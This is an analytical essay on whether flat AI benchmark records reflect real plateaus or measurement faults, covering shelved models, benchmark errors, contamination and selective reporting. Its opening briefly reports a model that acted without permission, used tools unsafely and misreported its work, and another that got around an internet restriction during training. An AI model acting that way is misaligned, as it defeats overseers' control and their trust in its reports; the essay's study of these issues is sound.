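In late September 2026, OpenAI abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, as the company confirmed (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued with a task without asking for permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. But it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes it as more capable at complex tasks.

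A chart of released models leaves out GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI's line stays level after GPT-6 Astra until another model comes out, even if GPT-6.1 Astra would have set a record. It is hard to judge how much ability the chart leaves out without benchmark scores. Some of the gain may also have depended on the fault. A model that keeps going when it should stop and ask may complete more benchmark tasks as a result, and fixing the fault could lower its score.

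OpenAI had another safety problem that month. On September 20, an unnamed research model got around a restriction on internet access during training. OpenAI stopped the run and then halted training, evaluations and some other uses of its most powerful models until it had added safeguards. Unlike shelving a finished model, which hides ability that already exists, halting training delays the ability itself. A long enough halt would cause a real capability plateau, even if the technology had not reached its limits.

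### Anthropic's pause

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed both model releases and training. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei announced in an essay that the company would pause the general release of new advanced models. He also moved the start of training for the next one from November to January.

The release pause could immediately flatten Anthropic's line on the chart while its internal models continue to improve. It would affect the overall record only if no other developer released a better model during the pause. When the pause ends, Anthropic's score should jump by roughly the progress it had held back.

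The training delay will take longer to show up because the delayed model doesn't exist yet. At 15 ECI points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.7 points, which is less than the average winning margin since 2024 and well within the uncertainty of a single score. Even if the delay postpones a record by the full six weeks, nobody will be able to identify the effect from the chart alone.

Tech Trenches doubts that the measures were much of a sacrifice for Anthropic, because it had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in early November. The pause therefore can't explain a flat record score before December, but it could still have an effect, since it applies to later models.

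### What release dates can show about motive

A developer that releases a model very soon after a rival's may have been waiting for the rival, may have just finished testing, or may have brought the launch forward by a few days to get back into the news. Only the first explanation means it had been holding ability in reserve. A slow response doesn't show that a developer lacks a stronger model, because it may have one and be unwilling to release it for safety reasons.

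A better test would compare each model's release date with the date it was ready. If developers hold models back to answer rivals, they should wait longer while they are ahead and release quickly once someone overtakes them. If they wait because of safety concerns, the delay should depend mainly on what the model can do and how it behaves. This test requires internal dates for many models from several developers, and companies rarely publish those dates.

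Even that pattern would need careful interpretation, because a company loses less by delaying a release when it is ahead. By Amodei's account, Anthropic had a lead of several months when it held Mythos back. A company with no lead might have released a similar model sooner, even if it was equally worried about cyberattacks. How long a company waits would then depend on its rivals' scores, even if it had no plan to beat them by a small margin.

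The most revealing cases occur when a rival takes the lead while a developer is withholding a model because of a specific problem. If the developer then releases the model at once with the problem unsolved, the stated reason probably wasn't the main one. If it keeps withholding the model and loses sales, the safety explanation becomes much more credible. Release dates can help identify these cases, but judging them also requires knowing what model the developer had, when it had it, and whether it fixed the problem before launch.

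## Audits of the benchmarks themselves

Faults in a benchmark can stop the best score from rising, regardless of what developers have trained or held back. Anyone who can see the questions can check them for faults, whereas outsiders can rarely check a company's motives.

### How common saturation is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares 60 text-based benchmarks, most of which major developers use in their own reports. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the benchmark's maximum, and stagnated when the scores are close together but well below that maximum. A measurement ceiling would produce saturation, while a capability plateau could produce stagnation.

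Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the noise in the scores:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the top five models are tied and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high.

The index uses a larger standard error than usual because it replaces the number of questions with its square root, to keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results. A benchmark with 500 questions counts as if it had about 22. If the best model scores 80% on it and the fifth-best 72.5%, the index still shows high saturation, although the 7.5-point gap is statistically significant by Miller's formula, as is any gap above about 5 points.

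OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, reports that the best model scored 96.0% and the fifth-best 93.7% on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. These scores give an index of 0.93, or very high saturation, but the index would be only 0.34 if calculated with the full number of questions. On the corrected version of FrontierMath's Tier 4, the best model scored 97.6% and the fifth-best 73.2%. The index there is 0.18, which counts as low saturation even though the best score has almost no room left to rise.

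The index measures how tightly the top models cluster, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as their estimate of the maximum, so the leading model always scores at the estimated maximum. Five models tied at 30% would get an index of 1, as would five tied at 95%.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks, or nearly half, had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. That share depends heavily on the formula. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions instead of its square root, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category out of five. But the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, so comparisons between benchmarks are more reliable than that share.

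Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated, with the share rising from 43% of those less than two years old to 55% of those more than five years old. This trend isn't statistically significant on its own, but when Akhtar and colleagues analyzed all the properties together, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. Age could matter because developers have spent years training models for the same test, or simply because models have had longer to improve since an old benchmark was released.

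Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. With 16 times as many questions, the standard error in the index is half as large, so the same gap between models gives a lower index. More questions make it easier to tell models apart, but don't necessarily leave more room for scores to rise.

Benchmarks experts put together were less saturated than others of similar age. One example is ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. But five models scored between 97.5% and 98.5% on its first version in OpenAI's September 2026 comparison, so expert work seems to delay saturation without preventing it.

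### Why hiding the questions gave little protection

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. This counts against the idea that scores converge mainly because developers train on leaked questions, since the top models' scores should then stay apart for longer on private benchmarks. How often a benchmark appeared in developers' reports also had almost no relation to its saturation (a correlation of 0.05), although developers have the most reason to train for the benchmarks they advertise.

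The study provides little evidence on private benchmarks because it included only four. Akhtar and colleagues count eight in another copy of the paper, so the classification is also uncertain. Even if hiding the questions had protected all four from saturation, the result would not have been statistically significant. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were saturated, so four picked at random would include no saturated ones about 6% of the time.

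The finding also does not rule out narrow fitting without leaks, since developers can still train on similar questions. Leaked questions could also badly inflate scores on public benchmarks without the index detecting it. If they add five points to every top model's score, the gaps between the models stay the same and the index barely changes.

A private benchmark can also have a faulty answer key, and fewer outsiders are in a position to notice.

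### SWE-bench Verified

In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 74.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and Claude Opus 4.1 scored within a point of that, which some commentators called a ceiling.

OpenAI had created the benchmark a year earlier by having software engineers review 1,699 tasks from an older one and keeping 500. Each task gives the model an issue reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before the fix. The model changes the code without seeing the tests that will grade it. The new code has to pass all the tests, some of which check that the issue is gone and others that everything else still works.

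The tie meant little by itself. With 500 tasks, a score near 75% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the gap between two models has to exceed 5 points to be statistically significant, or about 4 if the models tend to fail the same tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI also tested GPT-5 on only 477 of the tasks, while Anthropic was by then testing its newer models on all 500. GPT-5's score on the full set could have been anywhere from 71.5% to 76.1%, depending on how it would have done on the other 23.

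The record then rose to 80.9% within six months, more than chance would explain, so 75% was not a ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in February 2026, almost level with the record. That month, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and advised other developers to do the same.

#### What the audit found

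OpenAI had examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or 82 of them:

- In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions that differed in some detail from the original. One test looks for a function called get_annotation, a name that the task description never mentions. A model that fixes the problem with a function of any other name fails.
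- In 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description didn't ask for. One description covers a single bug, but the tests cover three, because the original programmer had fixed three at once.
- The other seven had various faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, so a model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%. Epoch AI had previously estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, which implies a ceiling of 90% to 95%, but it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

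With a ceiling of 83.6%, a model could beat the record of 80.9% by only about 14 tasks. The ceiling also makes the progress since August look larger. If the leading models solved none of the faulty tasks, they went from failing about 10% of the sound tasks to failing about 3%.

But models did solve some of the faulty tasks, apparently because they had learned about the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the Django project, requires a parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django added this parameter around version 4.1.

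OpenAI then looked for contamination in three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For every task, GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to try to get each model to reveal details it could only have known from training. All three reproduced parts of some task descriptions or solutions. Gemini wrote out details of one task's description and fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task's ID.

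#### What this does to the record

The faulty tests lowered scores, and contamination raised them. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the record has risen since GPT-5. This doesn't show that contamination caused the rise, because GPT-5 may have solved many of the same tasks. OpenAI doesn't say how many of them GPT-5 solved, or estimate how many points contamination added to any model's score.

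OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real software development. Its evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, since some of the gains may have come from sound tasks that earlier models couldn't solve. But the audit does show that a difference of a few points between scores near 80% is a poor guide to coding ability. OpenAI isn't a neutral judge, because it competes with the other developers on this benchmark, though it was also criticizing its own work.

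The measurement ceiling explains why the record had to flatten in the low 80s, but not why there was a tie in August 2025, when the record was still almost 9 points below the ceiling. Two models of similar ability and ordinary noise are enough to explain that tie. The ECI record rose by about 6 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026, so the best models kept improving throughout this period.

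### FrontierMath

FrontierMath's problems are mostly private, which should have protected it from the leaks that affected SWE-bench Verified, but it had far more errors. The first version contained 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4. Epoch AI estimated at release that 7% of the problems were faulty.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then went through the set, and Epoch AI released a corrected version on June 12. The changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrected and 5 removed problems in Tiers 1–3, and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4. In total, Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

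#### What the errors did to scores

If a model gets no credit for faulty problems, then

score on version 1 = (1 − error rate) × share of sound problems solved

With Epoch AI's error rates, the highest possible scores were about 57% on Tiers 1–3 and 60% on Tier 4. The errors also slowed the rise of the record score long before it reached those limits. A model that went from solving 50% of the sound problems in Tiers 1–3 to solving 70% would have raised its score from 28.5% to 39.9%, a gain of 11 points instead of 20.

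Epoch AI mistook such a limit for a lack of ability in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). GPT-5 solved 29% of Tiers 1–3 in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs, and each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Across all the runs that Epoch AI had collected from all models, 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. Epoch AI estimated that more runs of the same models would not raise this above 70%. It knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems but allowed for errors in 10%, and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably beyond current models.

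By October 2025, models had collectively solved 57% of the problems, which matches the ceiling implied by the later error count. The match may be partly luck, because a model can sometimes guess what a badly worded problem was meant to ask and get credit for it. But it suggests that the models had already solved most of the sound problems and that many of the rest were unsolvable.

The errors also misled forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 as 40%, and the actual score as 40.7%. By the formula above, that score means the best model solved about 70% of the sound problems. Anyone who forecast 40% believing that few problems were faulty got the score right but badly underestimated the model.

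#### Scores on the corrected version

According to Digital Applied (2026), Epoch AI found that every model scored higher on the corrected version, while the rankings stayed similar. Errors that denied all the models credit for correct answers would produce this pattern. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro each scored about 87% on Tiers 1–3, 30 points above the old ceiling.

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement gives these scores for Tier 4. After Epoch AI's corrections, it has 43 problems, of which 41 are private.

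| Model | Score on Tier 4, version 2 | Equivalent number of problems, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30 |

GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by almost 10 points on FrontierMath Tier 4, but that is a difference of only four problems, too few to be statistically significant. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which could favour its own models but can't explain why Anthropic's models also score high. Only one Tier 4 problem remains unsolved, so the record will stay almost flat however much models improve.

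In March 2025, Todd forecast that the best FrontierMath score would reach 32% by the end of 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared that forecast with the 94% that models had reached by September. The 94% must come from the corrected version of the benchmark, because errors limited scores on the old version to about 60%. It most likely refers to Tiers 1–3, because it doesn't match GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on Tier 4.

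Todd made his forecast when only the uncorrected version existed. His forecast of 32% on that version corresponds to about 56% of the sound problems, so on a like-for-like basis it was about 38 points too low, not 62. He still greatly underestimated progress, but the change of version explains a large part of the apparent miss.

### How to find a measurement ceiling

Anyone with access to a benchmark's questions can find out whether faulty items are holding its record down:

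1. Run the top models from several developers many times and collect the items that all of them fail.
2. Have experts check the question, the answer key and the grading for each of these items.
3. Correct the faulty items, or remove them if they can't be fixed, and score both old and new models again.

Repeated runs keep a chance failure from being mistaken for a fault in the question. Using several developers' models helps to exclude items that are hard only for one company's models. OpenAI chose its 138 tasks with o3 alone, so its engineers probably spent time on some that other models could already solve. Even with only 138 tasks, six reviewers for each meant at least 828 reviews. AI can reduce this work by flagging suspicious items, as it did for FrontierMath. However, the AI-assisted review there flagged only about a third of the problems, and 42% were eventually found to have errors,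 so it probably missed some.

Answers that the grader rejects can help auditors find errors in a benchmark. The changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a public problem with an error in its wording. Several models had answered 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as written. When models from different developers agree on a long number that the answer key rejects, the key or the wording is probably wrong. An expert still has to check, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistake.

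Experts should also check a random sample of the items that models pass. Checking only the failures finds errors that lower scores but misses tests that accept wrong answers. If a model passes an item that should be impossible, as GPT-5.2 did, the solution may have been in its training data.

How to rescore a benchmark depends on the fault. In January 2026, before the full review, Epoch AI found two faulty problems in Tier 4. One had an error in its grading program, so Epoch AI could regrade the old answers. The other had an error in the problem itself, so Epoch AI had to give the corrected version to every model that had scored above 10%. GPT-5.2 Pro gained credit for both, which added about 4 points to its score on the 48 private problems, enough to change a close ranking.

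In a made-up example, a benchmark has 500 items. Every top model fails the same 100, and the best model solves the other 400, for a score of 80%. Experts find that 80 of the 100 failed items are faulty, which puts the measurement ceiling at 84%. If the model solves 70 of those 80 after they are corrected, its score rises to 94%, and the faulty items had been keeping its score down. If it solves only 10, its score rises to 82%, and most of the corrected items are too hard for it.

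A jump to 94% still wouldn't show that models had improved while the record was flat, because older models might score just as high on the corrected benchmark. If the model that led at the start of the flat stretch scores 85% and the newest one scores 94%, the errors had masked progress. If both score 94%, the record is still flat after the correction, and a capability plateau remains possible.

After the expert review of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI switched to SWE-bench Pro instead of correcting the old tests. On this newer coding benchmark, the same probing found fewer and milder signs of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete solution. Correcting the old tests would not have removed the solutions from the models' training data. But without corrected scores for the models of 2025 and early 2026, nobody can tell how much progress the faulty tests hid, or how much of the measured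 progress came from memorized solutions.

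## Comparing benchmarks that developers advertise with those they do not

OpenAI's audit showed that several models had learned parts of SWE-bench Verified, but it covered only one benchmark. A broader way to look for narrow fitting is to compare the benchmarks that developers advertise with those they don't. Better general ability should raise scores on both, while narrow fitting should raise them mostly on the advertised ones, because a developer gains little from training for a test whose results it won't publish.

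The comparison needs at least two models, because benchmarks differ in difficulty. If a model scores 80% on an advertised benchmark and 60% on an unadvertised one, the unadvertised one may just be harder. But if a rival also scores 80% on the advertised benchmark and gets 70% on the other, the first model does worse on the unadvertised benchmark than its advertised score suggests. Narrow fitting is one possible reason. Or the model may be better at the kind of task in the advertised benchmark, or its developer may have looked at all its results and advertised the best one.

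This comparison cannot show whether developers are aiming at the leader's score. A developer that stops improving its model once it has passed the leader scores lower than it could have on every benchmark, advertised or not, so developers could be holding back even if models did equally well on both kinds.

### A test across 19 benchmarks

Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the ECI, used it to look for this kind of difference. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight developers had ever published a score on it. The eight included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, which funded the work. Of the 41 benchmarks they classified, 26 met the definition. The test then had four steps:

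1. They kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later, because the unadvertised ones tended to be newer and harder. This left nine advertised benchmarks, which they compared with the ten unadvertised ones that had scores for the most models.
2. They estimated every model's capability twice, once from each group. Separate estimates would normally be on different scales, so they put one benchmark, the anchor, in both groups and fixed its difficulty and slope.
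3. They calculated how much higher the models' capability was on the advertised group, on average.
4. They repeated this with each benchmark as the anchor and averaged the results. (The paper counts 20 anchors, although nine and ten make 19.)

Measured capability was 0.12 units higher on the advertised benchmarks than on the unadvertised ones. At the paper's rate of progress, 0.55 units a year, that is about a fifth of a year of progress, though the paper gives a sixth. The gap equals about 3 ECI points, more than the average winning margin of 2.1.

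To test whether chance could explain the difference, Ho and colleagues split the benchmarks into two random groups 100 times for each anchor. The random groups differed by at least as much as the real ones in 22% of splits on average, ranging from 10% to 37% depending on the anchor, so the difference is not statistically significant. Repeating the test with different anchors adds little evidence, because every repetition uses mostly the same scores.

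A test this noisy can detect only a large effect. If the random differences roughly follow a normal distribution, the difference between advertised and unadvertised benchmarks would have had to reach about 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress, to be significant. Two or three months of narrow fitting would usually go undetected.

The definition of "optimized-for" also weakens the test. A benchmark counts as optimized-for if one developer has published one score on it, even if no developer trained for it. FrontierMath counts, although most of its problems are private. The date limit removed MMLU and GPQA Diamond, which developers have advertised for years. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) ranked benchmarks by how widely developers promoted them in 2025. Only two of the nine benchmarks in the test, SWE-bench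 Verified and Aider Polyglot, are in its top 15.

Even with more data, the test could detect fitting only if some models were fitted to the benchmark more than others. In the ECI formula, a score depends on the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. Suppose training for a benchmark raises every model's score as much as 3 extra points of capability would. The statistical program can match the new scores exactly by lowering its estimate of the benchmark's difficulty by 3 points, which leaves the capability estimates unchanged.

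### Claude models and coding

Claude models scored higher than Ho and colleagues' method predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images.

Optimizing for code can mean building a model that programs well, or one that does well on a particular coding test. An analysis by Greg Burnham for Epoch AI found that, across many benchmarks, Claude models tend to be strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics. This pattern suggests a real difference in skills, but it doesn't rule out some extra fitting to SWE-bench Verified, whose questions and solutions are public.

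CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, developed a private coding benchmark called PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language and has to pass hidden tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 87.1% to 81.0% on SWE-bench Verified but trailed it by 60.7% to 78.0% on PortBench. Chance would not readily explain either gap.

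Narrow fitting to SWE-bench Verified would produce this reversal. But rewriting a whole program is a different task from fixing a bug in a Python project, and GPT-5.5 may be better at rewriting. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 89.6% and 80.1%, so the weakness on PortBench isn't common to all Claude models.

### Open-weight models on public and private benchmarks

The clearest sign that developers fit models to some benchmarks more than others comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A 2026 analysis on LessWrong measured how long these models take to catch up with closed ones on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones.

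The analysts set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model reaching a threshold and the first open-weight model reaching it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview came out on September 12, 2024, and passed several thresholds that DeepSeek's R1 reached on January 20, 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. If the same two models were first at several thresholds on one benchmark, the analysts counted the pair only once. This gave about 110 measurements.

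The most recent gaps are about 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Both gaps were smallest around the release of R1 and have grown since. The analysts suspect that developers of open-weight models filter out less benchmark material from their training data, train more for the tests, or both.

The analysts dated each gap by when the open-weight model came out. Dating it by the closed model's release would make recent gaps look too short, because the longest ones haven't ended yet. But their method measures how long a closed model's lead lasted, which can overstate how far behind the open-weight model was when it came out. If the first open-weight model to pass 30% does so ten months after a closed model did, and scores 45%, the gap at 30% is ten months, even if closed models reached 45% only five months earlier.

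The public and private benchmarks also differ in other ways that could affect the result:

- **Type of task.** Most of the public benchmarks consist of exam questions, mathematics or coding. The private ones include abstract puzzles, unusual machine learning problems and long documents. All three benchmarks that the analysts classed as reasoning are private, so they couldn't separate the effect of privacy from that of the subject.
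- **Source of the scores.** On only six of the 17 benchmarks did one independent evaluator test every model in a comparable way. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K come mostly from developers.
- **Hosting.** To keep their questions private, some evaluators run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies. A faulty installation can lower a model's score.
- **Access.** OpenAI's promise not to train on the FrontierMath problems it could see was only verbal, according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026). Any advantage from this would make the private gap look too large.

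Many benchmarks also lack scores for some important models, so the analysts left out thresholds where a missing model would probably have changed the result substantially. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these decisions, and the analysts overruled some of them, always to include more data.

### Testing DeepSeek and Z.ai's claims

CAISI's tests avoid several of these problems. CAISI downloads open-weight models, runs them on its own servers, and checks the installation by reproducing the developer's published score on GPQA Diamond. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 with nine benchmarks it had chosen before seeing the results. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

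The table compares V4 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, with two closed models. All the scores come from CAISI.

| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | Private | 44% | 42% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 46% | – | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 32% | 39% | 46% | 71% |
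| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | Public | 74% | 75% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | Public | 74% | 75% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Public | 90% | 91% | 91% | 96% |

DeepSeek's V4 was 14 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6 on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond, three benchmarks on which DeepSeek had not reported scores. On the three it had reported, V4 was at most 5 points behind on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond and slightly ahead on FrontierScience. The gaps were smaller on the reported benchmarks partly because scores near 100% leave little room for a difference. Comparing the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) adjusts for this, but a difference remains. Opus 4.6's odds were 1.8 to 2 times V4's on the three unreported benchmarks, compared with 1.3 times on SWE-bench Verified and 1.1 times on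 GPQA Diamond.

The hacking benchmark is public, so secrecy can't be the only thing that matters. V4 may be weaker on tests that DeepSeek doesn't advertise, or on long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles of any kind. It did well on CAISI's mathematics tests, scoring 96% against Opus 4.6's 94% on one that CAISI based on the Stanford Math Tournament. The difference between two months and eight also reflects DeepSeek's choice of what to report, so it doesn't measure only the effect of training for the test.

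GLM-5.2 shows a similar pattern. Z.ai placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but on PortBench it scored 18 points below the older Opus 4.6. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench for faults, and CAISI belongs to a government that has a stake in how US and Chinese models compare. Still, CAISI used the same test for both countries' models and couldn't have chosen it based on these results.

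Other evidence is less consistent. The newsletter Interconnects agrees that open-weight models are far behind on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, but calls them unexpectedly strong on many obscure benchmarks, where fitting should help least. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months on the ECI since January 2026, but expects the true gap to be larger because they do worse on private benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a wider gap on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 instead suggest a smaller gap on hacking than overall, since it matched a model four months older on hacking and one six months older overall. The size of the gap evidently depends on which tests an evaluator chooses, even within one subject.

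### How both results can hold

Ho and colleagues averaged over all the models in their data, while the LessWrong analysis compared two groups of models. If a third of the models gained four months on advertised benchmarks and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be 1.3 months, which is too small for Ho and colleagues' test to detect. Their data also end in 2025, before DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 came out.

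The two studies also classify the benchmarks differently, with FrontierMath counted as advertised in one and private in the other. If developers fit their models to public questions, FrontierMath would reduce the difference that Ho and colleagues were looking for. Their estimate is also positive. It doesn't rule out fitting, and it is small enough to be compatible with substantial fitting by some developers.

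Developers of open-weight models can't have raised the ECI record by fitting their models to benchmarks, because closed models have set every record since GPT-4. But fitting can make their models look closer to the leader than they are. At 15 ECI points a year, the extra four months of lag on private benchmarks amount to about 5 points, more than twice the average winning margin. Some models that score just below the record on a public benchmark may therefore be well behind the leader in general ability.

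It is unclear how much the leading closed developers fit their own models to public benchmarks. Comparing them with open-weight developers can't settle this, because if both groups gained four months on public benchmarks, the gap between them would be the same as on private ones. The LessWrong analysts think closed developers also fit their models to public benchmarks, but less than open-weight developers do.

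Researchers can test for narrow fitting by comparing a model's scores on a benchmark's original questions and on slightly altered versions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes MaxxBench, a test that changes the requirements or starting code of familiar programming tasks. Recent frontier models scored much lower on the altered tasks. If those tasks are no harder than the originals, this drop is more direct evidence that the models are narrowly fitted to the benchmark than a comparison between unrelated benchmarks would be. More seriously, the paper reports that some models that had received only their initial training reproduced complete benchmark questions and reference answers that weren't in the prompt.

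### Checking developers' own scores

Developers could also make their models look better by misreporting their scores. Epoch AI checked for this by running GPQA Diamond itself on one leading model from each of eight developers.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
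| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Epoch AI compared its own scores with those published by seven developers. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. Six of the seven developers' published scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. If scores were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least six of seven would be too high about 6% of the time.

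Epoch AI's test is also rather lenient. Its standard errors of 2 to 3 points are about what Miller's formula gives for a random sample of 198 questions. But the developers and Epoch AI used the same 198 questions, so an unusually easy or hard selection would affect both scores equally. The uncertainty about the difference is therefore smaller, and a gap of 2 or 3 points may mean more than the test implies. Even so, such gaps are too small to suggest that developers invent their scores.

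Reproducing a score doesn't rule out narrow fitting, because a model that has memorized the answers will do equally well for anyone who asks the same questions. A check on one benchmark also can't show what a developer did on others. Llama 4 Maverick passed Epoch AI's check, but *The Benchmark Trap* quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

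### What developers choose to report

A developer can publish only accurate scores and still give a misleading picture by leaving others out. Baack and colleagues collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Even the most popular, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

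Developers also increasingly test their models on benchmarks they helped create. Baack and colleagues counted 36 of these, more than half published in 2025. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own.

This variety makes it hard to compare models, but it doesn't prove that developers hide bad results. The announcements cover image, audio and video models as well as chatbots, which need different tests. Baack and colleagues also looked only at announcements, so a score missing there may appear in a technical report. To prove selective reporting, we would need the scores that developers measured but left out.

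A developer that chooses which benchmarks to advertise can make an ordinary model look like a leader. If 11 equally able models each take 20 benchmarks, with independent luck on each, any one model has an 85% chance of coming first on at least one benchmark and will win almost two on average. If its developer advertises only those, readers will see new records from a model that is no better than its rivals.

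#### Effects on a chart of records

Leaving out low scores doesn't change the record, but it can create false evidence that developers aim at the leader's score. Suppose ten models score just above the record and ten just below. If developers publish all ten higher scores but only five of the lower ones, twice as many published scores will fall just above the record as just below it. The same pattern would appear if developers had trained their models just enough to beat the record.

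A record can also stand because the best developers have stopped reporting scores. In 2025, MMLU was the sixth most popular benchmark in announcements of open-weight models, but only 35th for closed ones. Since closed models are usually the most capable, the MMLU record may have stood partly because the developers most able to beat it had stopped reporting their scores. The same could happen to SWE-bench Verified now that OpenAI no longer reports scores on it.

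Developers can raise a record score by choosing how to run the test. When CAISI tested models on mathematics for its GLM-5.2 report, it used a prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. Epoch AI warns that choices at every stage of testing make any two scores hard to compare. A developer that tries several set-ups and reports the best score also benefits from luck, even if the set-ups are equally good. Developers can do the same with models when they test private variants on Arena and publish only the best.

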